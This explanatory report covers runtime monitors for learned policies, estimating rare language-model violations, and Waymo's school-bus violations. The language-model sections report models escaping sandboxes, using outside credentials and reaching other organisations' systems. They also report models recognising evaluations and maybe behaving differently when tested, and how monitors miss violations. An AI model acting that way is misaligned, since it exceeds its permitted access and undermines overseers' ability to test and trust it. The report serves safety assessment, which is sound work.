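For 80% coverage, the monitor subtracts the error at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.5 m, from every new forecast. A forecast of 0.8 m then gives an adjusted margin of 0.3 m and no alarm, while a forecast of 0.4 m gives a margin of −0.1 m and triggers an alarm.

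If the next run comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case it is at most 0.5 m. This holds for any policy and any forecasting program, although a poor program will have large errors and cause many false alarms.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineers might have recorded. With so few runs, a particular monitor's true coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points, compared with about one point for 999 runs.

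**Coverage and miss rate measure different things.** With 99% coverage, the monitor fails to raise an alarm before a violation in at most 1% of all runs. If the policy breaks the rule in only 1 run in 1,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets this standard. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of this policy's violations, the engineers would need to keep missed violations to at most 1 in 100,000 runs, which takes at least 99,999 calibration runs. If they calibrated only on runs with violations, they would need 99 such runs, but the policy would take about 99,000 runs to produce them.

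Because coverage is an average over runs, it can also hide misses in rare situations. Suppose 2% of runs take place in poor light. If a monitor's allowance is large enough in 46% of those runs and 96% of the others, its average coverage is 95%. Recording more runs would make the estimate of this average more precise, but it would not make coverage more even across lighting conditions. The engineers could calibrate separately for poor light, but only if they already suspected that light mattered.

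The guarantee also depends on which errors the engineers use for calibration. If they use the error at one random moment from each run, the guarantee covers a random moment, and a run with 600 steps has many chances to include an exception. To cover whole runs, they can use the largest error in each run, which usually means a larger allowance and more false alarms. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for both kinds of calibration, with a permitted error of 10%.

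### Reconstructing a run from its log

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems* (FORTE 2025), Ghosh and André describe a monitor that examines a run after it has ended, without learning from past violations. It starts from the run's log, which may contain gaps and imprecise readings. A simulator generates random runs, and the monitor keeps those that fit every record in the log and checks them against the rule. The verdict is "unsafe" if one of them breaks the rule and "probabilistically safe" if K in a row obey it.

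A Bayesian hypothesis test determines K. It compares the hypothesis that a fitting run is safe with probability at least c with the hypothesis that this probability is lower. The Bayes factor B is how strongly the results must favour the first hypothesis over the second, and Ghosh and André set it to 100,000. The required number of safe runs is

K > ln(B + 1) / −ln(c)

For c = 0.99, K is 1,146. If 1% of the fitting runs were unsafe, the chance of drawing 1,146 safe ones in a row would be about 1 in 100,000. The usual 95% bound would require only 299 safe runs.

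Ghosh and André tried the method on simulations of a jet engine, an oscillator and a car with a neural network controller. The car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and all four analyses of its logs returned "probabilistically safe". For one jet engine log, the monitor found no unsafe run with c = 0.8, which requires 52 fitting runs, but found one with c = 0.99.

An "unsafe" verdict means that the log is consistent with a violation, which may or may not have happened. When the researchers doubled the imprecision of the jet engine's readings, the verdict changed from safe to unsafe. More frequent readings rule out more possible runs, but they also make it harder to find simulated runs that match the log. When the log's coverage rose from 3% to 11% of the time steps, the share of simulated runs that matched it fell from 31% to 2.7%, and the analysis time rose from 17 seconds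 to 226.

The paper reports no miss or false alarm rates. The 99% figure describes uncertainty about one past run, so it doesn't bound the probability of a violation in future runs. The method is most useful for investigating an incident, if the simulator reproduces the disturbances the real system encountered.

### Adding a fallback controller

An alarm prevents a violation only if something acts on it in time. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that can switch between two learned policies on a simulated humanoid robot that must not fall. One policy makes the robot walk, and the other is a fallback that only keeps it balanced. The monitor estimates whether the fallback could still bring the robot to a standstill within three seconds. It switches to the fallback if recovery looks unlikely or the situation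 is unfamiliar.

The researchers pushed the robot's pelvis, torso or foot for a random time up to a set maximum. They ran 4,096 trials at each setting, with a normal walking policy and with one impaired by added sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy and longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
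| Normal, 0.15 seconds | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Normal, 0.30 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Impaired, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Impaired, 0.30 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall, giving it a miss rate of zero, but nearly three quarters of the falls under the longest pushes still happened because the fallback controller couldn't save the robot. Under these pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of failure. The alarm rate of 20%, compared with a fall rate of 12%, suggests that the monitor raised a false alarm in roughly 9% of the runs that would have ended safely.

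A backup controller can end up issuing most of the commands. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares a learned policy with and without a shield on simulated rescue robots in a fire, with 250 test runs for each version. The shield replaced about 37% of the policy's commands and greatly reduced the measured harm, though not to zero. With an added rule that gave a backup controller permanent control after 40 steps in which the robot had explored nothing new, the share of successful missions rose from 30% to 40%, but the backup controller issued about 65% of the commands.

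In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied when an alarm is worth acting on. They recorded 1,562 runs of several versions of two learned policies for a simulated robot arm. Of these runs, 262 failed, all because the arm hadn't finished its task after 220 steps. They then restored the simulator to saved moments in the runs and tried different responses from each one.

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. It missed 12% of the failures in the main test of the first policy and 48% with the second policy. The false alarm rate was about 7% for both policies. In failed runs, the alarms came on average at step 133 for the first policy and step 129 for the second.

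The average alarm came too late for many failures. The first policy failed 66 times in this test. In 32 of those runs, the researchers found no moment when either continuing or switching to a scripted recovery was likely enough to succeed. In the other 34, the last such moment came at a median of step 64, long before the average alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how low a monitor's false alarm rate must be to save time overall if each alarm leads to a restart. They assumed that a restart takes ten times as long as a typical successful run. The first policy failed in 14% of its runs, so the monitor would have saved time only with a false alarm rate below 1%. Even a monitor that stopped every failing run at the first step would have needed a rate below about 3%.

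This limit shrinks almost in proportion to the failure rate. If the policy failed once in 1,000 runs, the limit for the same monitor would be about one false alarm in 13,000 successful runs. The calculation counts a failure only as lost time, and preventing an injury would justify many more false alarms. But for any given harm, the limit still falls as violations become rarer.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds before collisions and traffic violations in driving tests, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. With stricter thresholds, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds. These are maximum values, so they don't show whether a fallback controller would have enough time to act after the shortest warnings.

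### Monitors under changed conditions

A monitor's error rates can change on runs other than those used to tune it. The researchers set the arm monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7%. Another monitor in the same experiments, which used the policy's internal network values as input, had the same 5% target, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% on tasks held back from its training.

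A high detection score can also be an artifact of the test. Every failed run of the robot arm lasted the full 220 steps, so a program could separate failures from successes perfectly just by counting steps. On complete runs, the progress monitor scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its score fell to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only the early part of each run.

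The humanoid monitor performed better under changed conditions. Feng and colleagues tested it on situations that resembled its starting conditions and on others that followed a one-second push stronger than any in its training. Among the states it classified as recoverable, the share that were not rose only from 4.3% to 5.6%. False alarms increased more, with the share of recoverable states that it wrongly rejected rising from 4.4% to 10.7%.

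Conformal monitors lose their guarantee if the operating conditions differ from those of the calibration runs, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write is often the case in real systems. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, which is about learning temporal logic rules from data, they estimate how much more or less common each kind of run is in use than in calibration and reweight the calibration errors accordingly. This requires some data from the new conditions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* instead aims for a guarantee that holds as long as the change in conditions is limited. With this approach, the engineers in the warehouse example might have to subtract the largest error, 1.4 m, instead of 0.5 m. They would also have to decide how large a change to allow for, which they can't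 determine from the calibration runs.

**Testing the safety argument.** A monitor can also look for evidence that conditions have changed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial score. A neural network can learn such a function, but Marzari and colleagues note that verifying the learned function is then a separate problem.

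The monitor of Cao and colleagues keeps a number that behaves like a gambler's capital. It starts at 1, and after every step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in the danger score)

The monitor sets the stake λ before it measures the change. If the certificate is valid, the score isn't expected to rise, so the bets don't increase the capital on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore limits the false alarm rate to 5% per run, however often the monitor checks.

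This guarantee doesn't limit misses. With the largest stake the method allows, which is 1 divided by the current score, the capital equals the current score divided by the starting score. If the score climbs steadily from 0.02, the alarm comes at 0.4, when the capital reaches 20. If it starts at 0.1, the capital is only 10 when the score reaches 1, and the system may already be in an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues state that their monitor tests the certificate and doesn't directly predict violations.

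The monitor was also tested on a learned robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. Fewer runs became unsafe when an alarm triggered a preset intervention. Calculating the danger score and updating the monitor averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### The shortage of violations

Most of these experiments used policies or conditions in which failures were common, because training a monitor on violations and measuring its miss rate both require many violations. SMARLA's three policies broke their rules in 6% to 13% of the test runs, and the robot arms failed in 17%. The normal humanoid policy never fell in 4,096 trials without a push, so those trials can't show how many natural falls the monitor would catch. If a policy broke its rule once in a million runs, its developers would need about 215 million runs to collect as many violations as SMARLA's smallest training set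 contained.

Results from a weak policy may not carry over to a better one. The monitor prevented 57% to 70% of the impaired humanoid's falls, depending on the length of the pushes, but only 13% to 31% of the normal humanoid's falls. In the robot-arm experiments, the researchers found monitors that saved time overall only for policies they had deliberately weakened. As developers improve a policy, they remove the errors that are easiest to find, and the remaining ones may give a monitor different signals.

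Artificial faults and near misses can supply some of the missing data. In the humanoid study, a separate program learned to disturb the robot's hips and torso until it reached unfamiliar situations close to a fall, and the researchers recorded whether the balancing policy recovered. Over 30 rounds of this search, the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised after the hardest test pushes rose from about 43% to 87%. These pushes were twice as strong as those in the search and also struck the pelvis and feet, so the monitor had generalised beyond the disturbances used to train it.

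Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest another source, unsafe runs from the later stages of a policy's training, when it already behaves much like the final version. Uesato and colleagues' search for falls offers some support, although replaying old failures wasn't enough for some policies.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned policy that merges into highway traffic, with a fallback action that minimises the predicted risk. It measures safety by how often the car comes too close to another vehicle, because collisions are too rare in short simulations. This is a reasonable way to compare two controllers if close approaches and collisions have the same causes.

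Near misses may not be representative of the violations a monitor needs to catch. Suppose half of a warehouse robot's violations begin as near misses with people its camera detects, and the other half involve people the camera never detects. A monitor that uses the same camera could catch 99% of the near misses in a test and still miss about half of the violations. Staged faults can be unrepresentative in the same way.

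Some monitors need no examples of violations because they learn only from normal operation. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe one that Stocco and colleagues developed for self-driving software. It learned to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treated a poor reconstruction as a warning, identifying 77% of safety violations up to six seconds in advance. This approach can detect dangers that nobody thought to stage, but only if they look unusual, and it may also raise false alarms for unfamiliar but harmless scenes.

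## Rule-breaking by language-model agents in tests and in use

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The language model is the policy. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same instruction can therefore lead to a harmless run on one attempt and a violation on another. The model's training includes reinforcement learning, for example when developers reward it for finishing a task.

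Some rules for agents are as absolute as the warehouse rule. With ∨ for "or", the rule "never delete data without permission" reads

(¬delete U permission) ∨ G ¬delete

The agent must either delete nothing until it has permission or never delete anything. "Never use credentials from outside the task" has the simpler form "always not p", like the crossing rule. But the environment can include any website, computer or person the agent deals with, and developers have no usable model of it from which to build a shield. Checking every possible output is also infeasible. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

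*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in a million broke a rule, there would be about 2,500 violations a day.

### Estimating very rare violations

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

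An earlier method extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues introduced it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Each request has its own probability of a harmful answer. If F is the share of requests for which this probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n requests exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 has more than a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of including no such request, but a million requests in actual use will almost certainly include one. Jones and colleagues' method fits a curve to the highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests. Sampling enough answers to measure these probabilities took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead, which leaves out every other harmful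 answer.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harmful answers with importance sampling. They make such answers more common by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, then reweight the results to correct for this. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, for which plain sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many answers. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities.

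They also found that a harmless-looking rephrasing of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many people phrase the request in their own way.

**Iterative unalignment.** The method of Yang and colleagues reaches much rarer events by changing the model's weights:

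1. Make a copy of the model, and choose a score that tends to rise as a violation becomes more likely. The score must be computable from the copy's token probabilities, so that it gives guidance before any violation has occurred.
2. Generate 128 texts with the copy. Adjust its weights to raise the score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities.
3. Compare the importance weights of the texts. If a few texts dominate, increase the penalty. If the weights are more even than necessary, reduce it.
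4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds, then freeze the copy, generate new texts and reweight them to estimate the probability under the original model.

The penalty is meant to make the copy raise the rates of all kinds of violation by similar factors. Without it, training could increase only one easily found kind and make the others rarer than before.

The tests used 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. In most events, a particular word appeared in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁹, too low to check by plain sampling. Yang and colleagues calculated accurate reference values from the probability that the model assigns to the word at every step, whether or not it writes the word. To get an event's probability, they added up these probabilities until the word appeared and averaged the totals over ordinary texts.

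The table shows how many texts each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Iterative unalignment | Saving in computation, including training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rare word in 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times |
| Three words in a set order in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
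| Three words in any order in 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three very common words in a set order in 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 60 times slower) |

For single words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, 128 texts were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 Small for comparable single-word events of ten tokens.

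The savings were much smaller for the multi-word events, which are probably closer to an agent's rule-breaking because a violation often takes several steps. Yang and colleagues note that realistic failures have no known probabilities to check an estimate against. They also warn that even-looking weights don't prove that the copy has found every kind of violation. For example, if the score rewards delete commands but the agent can also destroy data by overwriting a file, the copy may rarely overwrite anything, and the estimate will then usually leave out those violations.

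Long runs add another difficulty because the probability ratios of all the tokens multiply, like those of the manoeuvres in the traffic tests. If the copy makes every token of a 50,000-token run 0.1% more likely, it makes the whole run about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely.

The splitting method of Liu and colleagues avoids these ratios by taking every token from the original model. At set points in the text, the program groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It then generates about the same number of continuations for each group, so improbable beginnings that seem likely to lead to a violation are continued more often than they would be in ordinary sampling. Weights record how probable each group was. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but with a poor grouping a typical test will still miss most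 rare violations.

Splitting needs a measure of progress towards a violation, but nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to one. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives the measure from examples. Its program runs each reply through Llama Guard, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and compresses that model's internal values to 64 numbers. The most accurate score in the experiments was a reply's position along the direction in which these numbers vary most. The program sets each level at a score that about a tenth of the current samples reach, until it reaches a fixed high-score threshold.

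A high score and a violation aren't the same thing, so the method applies a correction:

P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. Suppose 1 reply in 50,000 scores high, 90% of high-scoring replies are violations, and a quarter of all violations score high. The probability that a reply is a violation is then 1/50,000 × 0.9/0.25, or 7.2 in 100,000.

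Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a program that reads handwritten digits. A million random distortions of each image provided a reliable reference value of 0.403% for the average probability of a misreading. SCARCE's five best scores produced estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional splitting method produced an estimate of 0.96%.

They then applied it to replies from Llama-3.1-8B while a second language model tried to get it to produce unsafe content over 20 turns. Between 5% and 25% of attempts succeeded, depending on the turn. The researchers assumed that a share η of users behave like this attacker and that the others cause almost no violations, so the reference probability is η times the success rate. For values of η from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%,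 so the true error could be much larger.

The lowest target rate was 7.6 in a million, for a different type of attack. With 200,000 samples per level, the estimate was 40% too low using the old values for precision and recall, and 7% too high after the researchers recalculated them for the new attack. Developers would therefore need labelled examples of each new kind of attack, including kinds they haven't seen yet.

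Violations are rare in this experiment only because it assumes that few users are hostile. If other users also triggered a violation in 1 reply in 10,000, they would cause about as many violations as hostile users do with η at 1 in 1,000 and a success rate of 10%, and the reference value would be about half the true one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that η is a scaling factor, not a model of how users behave.

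SCARCE also comes with a guarantee that, under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 20 or more times the true probability. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 thus supports the conclusion that the true probability is at least 1 in 200,000. This is only a lower limit, and developers making a safety case need an upper limit to show that violations are rare.

None of these experiments measured an agent breaking a rule through its actions. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to whole conversations, which would need a simulated user. For an agent, developers would also have to simulate the computers and websites it uses.

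### Provoked violations and ordinary use

Published tests of current agents often measure how frequently an agent breaks a rule when it has the opportunity. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

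These percentages aren't violation probabilities for ordinary use, where most tasks offer no such opportunity. The rate in use is

(share of tasks with such an opportunity) × (violation rate when there is one)

If 1 task in 100 offered an opportunity like those in the scenarios, a violation rate of 3.1% would mean about 3 violations in 10,000 tasks. If only 1 task in 10,000 did, it would mean about 3 in a million. The test measures only how often a model breaks a rule when it has one of these opportunities, and it omits any kind of opportunity that isn't in a scenario. The comparison between models is more useful, because a thirteenfold drop suggests a large improvement in actual use as well, provided that the scenarios resemble real opportunities and that being tested didn't affect the models differently.

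Monitoring figures cover the agent's actual work, but they can understate how often tasks involve unwanted actions. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, about 2% of tasks will contain one. The count also includes only the actions the monitor detected.

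The measured rate of violations depends heavily on what counts as a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, a fourth that it had discovered since the first search, and no others as serious, a rate of 1 in 120 million. Neither rate estimates the probability of a violation in use, because neither set of transcripts is a sample of customers' tasks.

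### When a model recognises a test

Test runs may not represent ordinary use, even if the developers choose the tasks perfectly, because a language model may notice signs of a test in the text and act differently. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

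Considering the possibility doesn't prove that the model acted differently because of it, but the effect could be large. Let r be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. The test then measures

r × (violation rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (violation rate when it doesn't)

The second rate is usually the one that matters in use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of test runs (r = 96%). Its violation rate in the test is then 1 in 25,000, and it has a 67% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a violation. If it does, the zero-failure bound would be 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate in ordinary runs. If the agent never recognised the test, its chance of completing those runs without a violation would be less than 1 in 20,000.

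More test runs wouldn't correct this. Importance sampling could, but only if the developers knew which runs to reweight. They could keep only the runs in which the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs they keep may also be those in which the model had the least incentive to break a rule. Searching for rare violations can make the problem worse, because a scenario built to provoke one is likely to look less like ordinary work.

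Tests can also overestimate how often an agent will break rules in ordinary use, if it breaks more rules when it believes it is in a simulation. Such an agent can do real damage when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In the four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

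Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. Sampling runs from real use would avoid most of this difficulty, but developers would then learn about a violation only after it had happened.

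### Checking tool calls against written rules

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "delete this file" or "open this web address". A monitor can check each call against a list of written rules before the system carries it out, and block it or ask a person for approval. For the rule about deleting data, the monitor can record whether the user has approved deletions in each folder and block them until then. Blocking a call usually leaves everything as it was, so this monitor, unlike the warehouse monitor, doesn't need to predict where anything will be a few seconds later. It also works the same way whether or not the model has detected that it is being tested.

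Anthropic used a written rule of this kind to search its logs after the four incidents. The first stage checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Only four of those, about 1 in 2.3 million, turned out to contain an incident of that severity. A live monitor that stopped the agent at every sign of internet access would therefore have interrupted a lot of harmless work.

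The search caught all four known incidents, but with so few cases, the zero-failure bound means it could still miss up to 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the search, so they weren't an independent test of it.

Rules on tool calls work best when the call contains everything the rule mentions. A monitor can easily check "Never connect to an address outside this list", but it can check "Never use credentials from outside the task" only if someone has listed the credentials that belong to the task. The monitor also can't always tell from a call what its effects will be. A call that starts a maintenance program may contain only the program's name, not the files the program will delete.

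Other rules depend on meaning or purpose. An agent can break a rule against revealing confidential information with many different wordings that convey the same thing. With a rule such as "open only the files that the task requires", it may become clear only later which files the task requires. A monitor that follows one run at a time also can't check a rule that compares runs, such as "give two customers with the same claim the same answer".

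Developers can have a second language model read each call and decide whether it breaks a rule about meaning. This covers far more rules, but the developers then have to measure how often the second model misses violations, and real violations are as scarce as they are for other learned monitors.

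## Evidence from driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars are the largest field test so far of learned systems that must obey absolute rules. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles. Police, school districts and federal regulators keep their own records of how these cars behave, so outsiders can check at least part of what the company reports.

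### What the system learns and what checks it

Reinforcement learning is only one part of how Waymo trains its cars. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a large model combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. The large models can't run fast enough in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving but now has far more recordings of its cars driving themselves. Reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about a learned policy inside a larger system rather than reinforcement learning alone.

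A separate program in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this validation layer a "hard backstop". It acts as a runtime monitor or shield, but Waymo's description mentions no proof that it catches every violation. The layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so engineers would have to measure its miss rate as they would for any other learned monitor. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues that relying on a single AI system is risky because even the best models still hallucinate.

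Waymo's cars have two kinds of fallback. The company classes its system as "Level 4", meaning the car must handle failures and come to a safe stop without a human driver, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A car can also send a question to a person in a remote office. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before releasing a safety-relevant software update, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

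### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, the cars would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

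without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need to include about 96 deaths.

Waymo's fleet covers the distance faster. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put the fleet's mileage at about two million a week in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a rate at which 275 million miles take a little over two and a half years. Even 200 million miles without a death would fall short of 95% confidence, because human drivers would average 2.2 deaths over that distance and have an 11% chance of causing none. If one death occurred, the cars would need about 435 million miles to reach 95% confidence.

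These figures depend on the software staying the same, but Waymo updates it regularly. The human rate also covers rural roads and freeways across the country, while the taxis drive mostly in cities.

### The crash record

Crashes with injuries are much more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to compare how often driverless cars and human drivers have them. In December 2025, after well over 100 million miles, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers.

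Waymo's researchers calculate the number of crashes of each type per million miles and compare these rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, which they estimate from police reports and traffic volumes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than they estimated for human drivers.

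The estimated crash rate for human drivers is the weakest part of this comparison. Many people don't report minor crashes, so the researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Human drivers also have older cars on average and drive on different streets and at different times of day. The researchers work for the company whose cars they assess, and they choose the benchmark.

Estimates for the most serious crashes are less certain because there are few of them. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 crashes of some kind over the same distance and the driverless cars had two. That is a 90% reduction, but allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

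The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is fairly strong, because an error of 20% or 30% in the benchmark wouldn't explain a tenfold difference. But this evidence is about an average over all their miles, and a car can break a traffic law many times without hitting anyone.

### The school bus rule

Every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). The rules for wider roads vary. Buses signal with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side. Written as a hard rule for a driverless car, the requirement is "always not (passing the bus and stop arm extended)", which has the same form as the warehouse rule.

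On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting off students. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing the extended stop arm and coming near the students. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency had only this incident on file, but it judged earlier similar ones likely, partly because the cars drove so many miles.

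The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses. It found violations going back to the start of the school year in August, none of which its bus drivers had reported (Fox 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district had documented 19 violations by late November, when Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the roads at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend its service (Axios (2025), *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

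Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The case shows that an update to one part of a learned system can make the system break an unrelated rule.

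The company's engineers found the problem in October while studying a rise in such events. They released a software correction between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The recall report doesn't mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer had no rule for this situation or relied on the same mistaken judgement as the rest of the software.

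The faulty software release may not explain all the violations either. Waymo says the release reached most cars in mid-September and dates the first known event to 22 September, but the Austin district's count starts in August.

### After the fix

Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents are weak evidence against the fix because some of the cars may still have had the old version. They occurred between Waymo's letter of 5 November and the district's reply of 20 November, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, and Waymo didn't finish rolling out the update until 17 November.

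Later violations are harder to dismiss. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus during this stop, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles, and none of them crashed.

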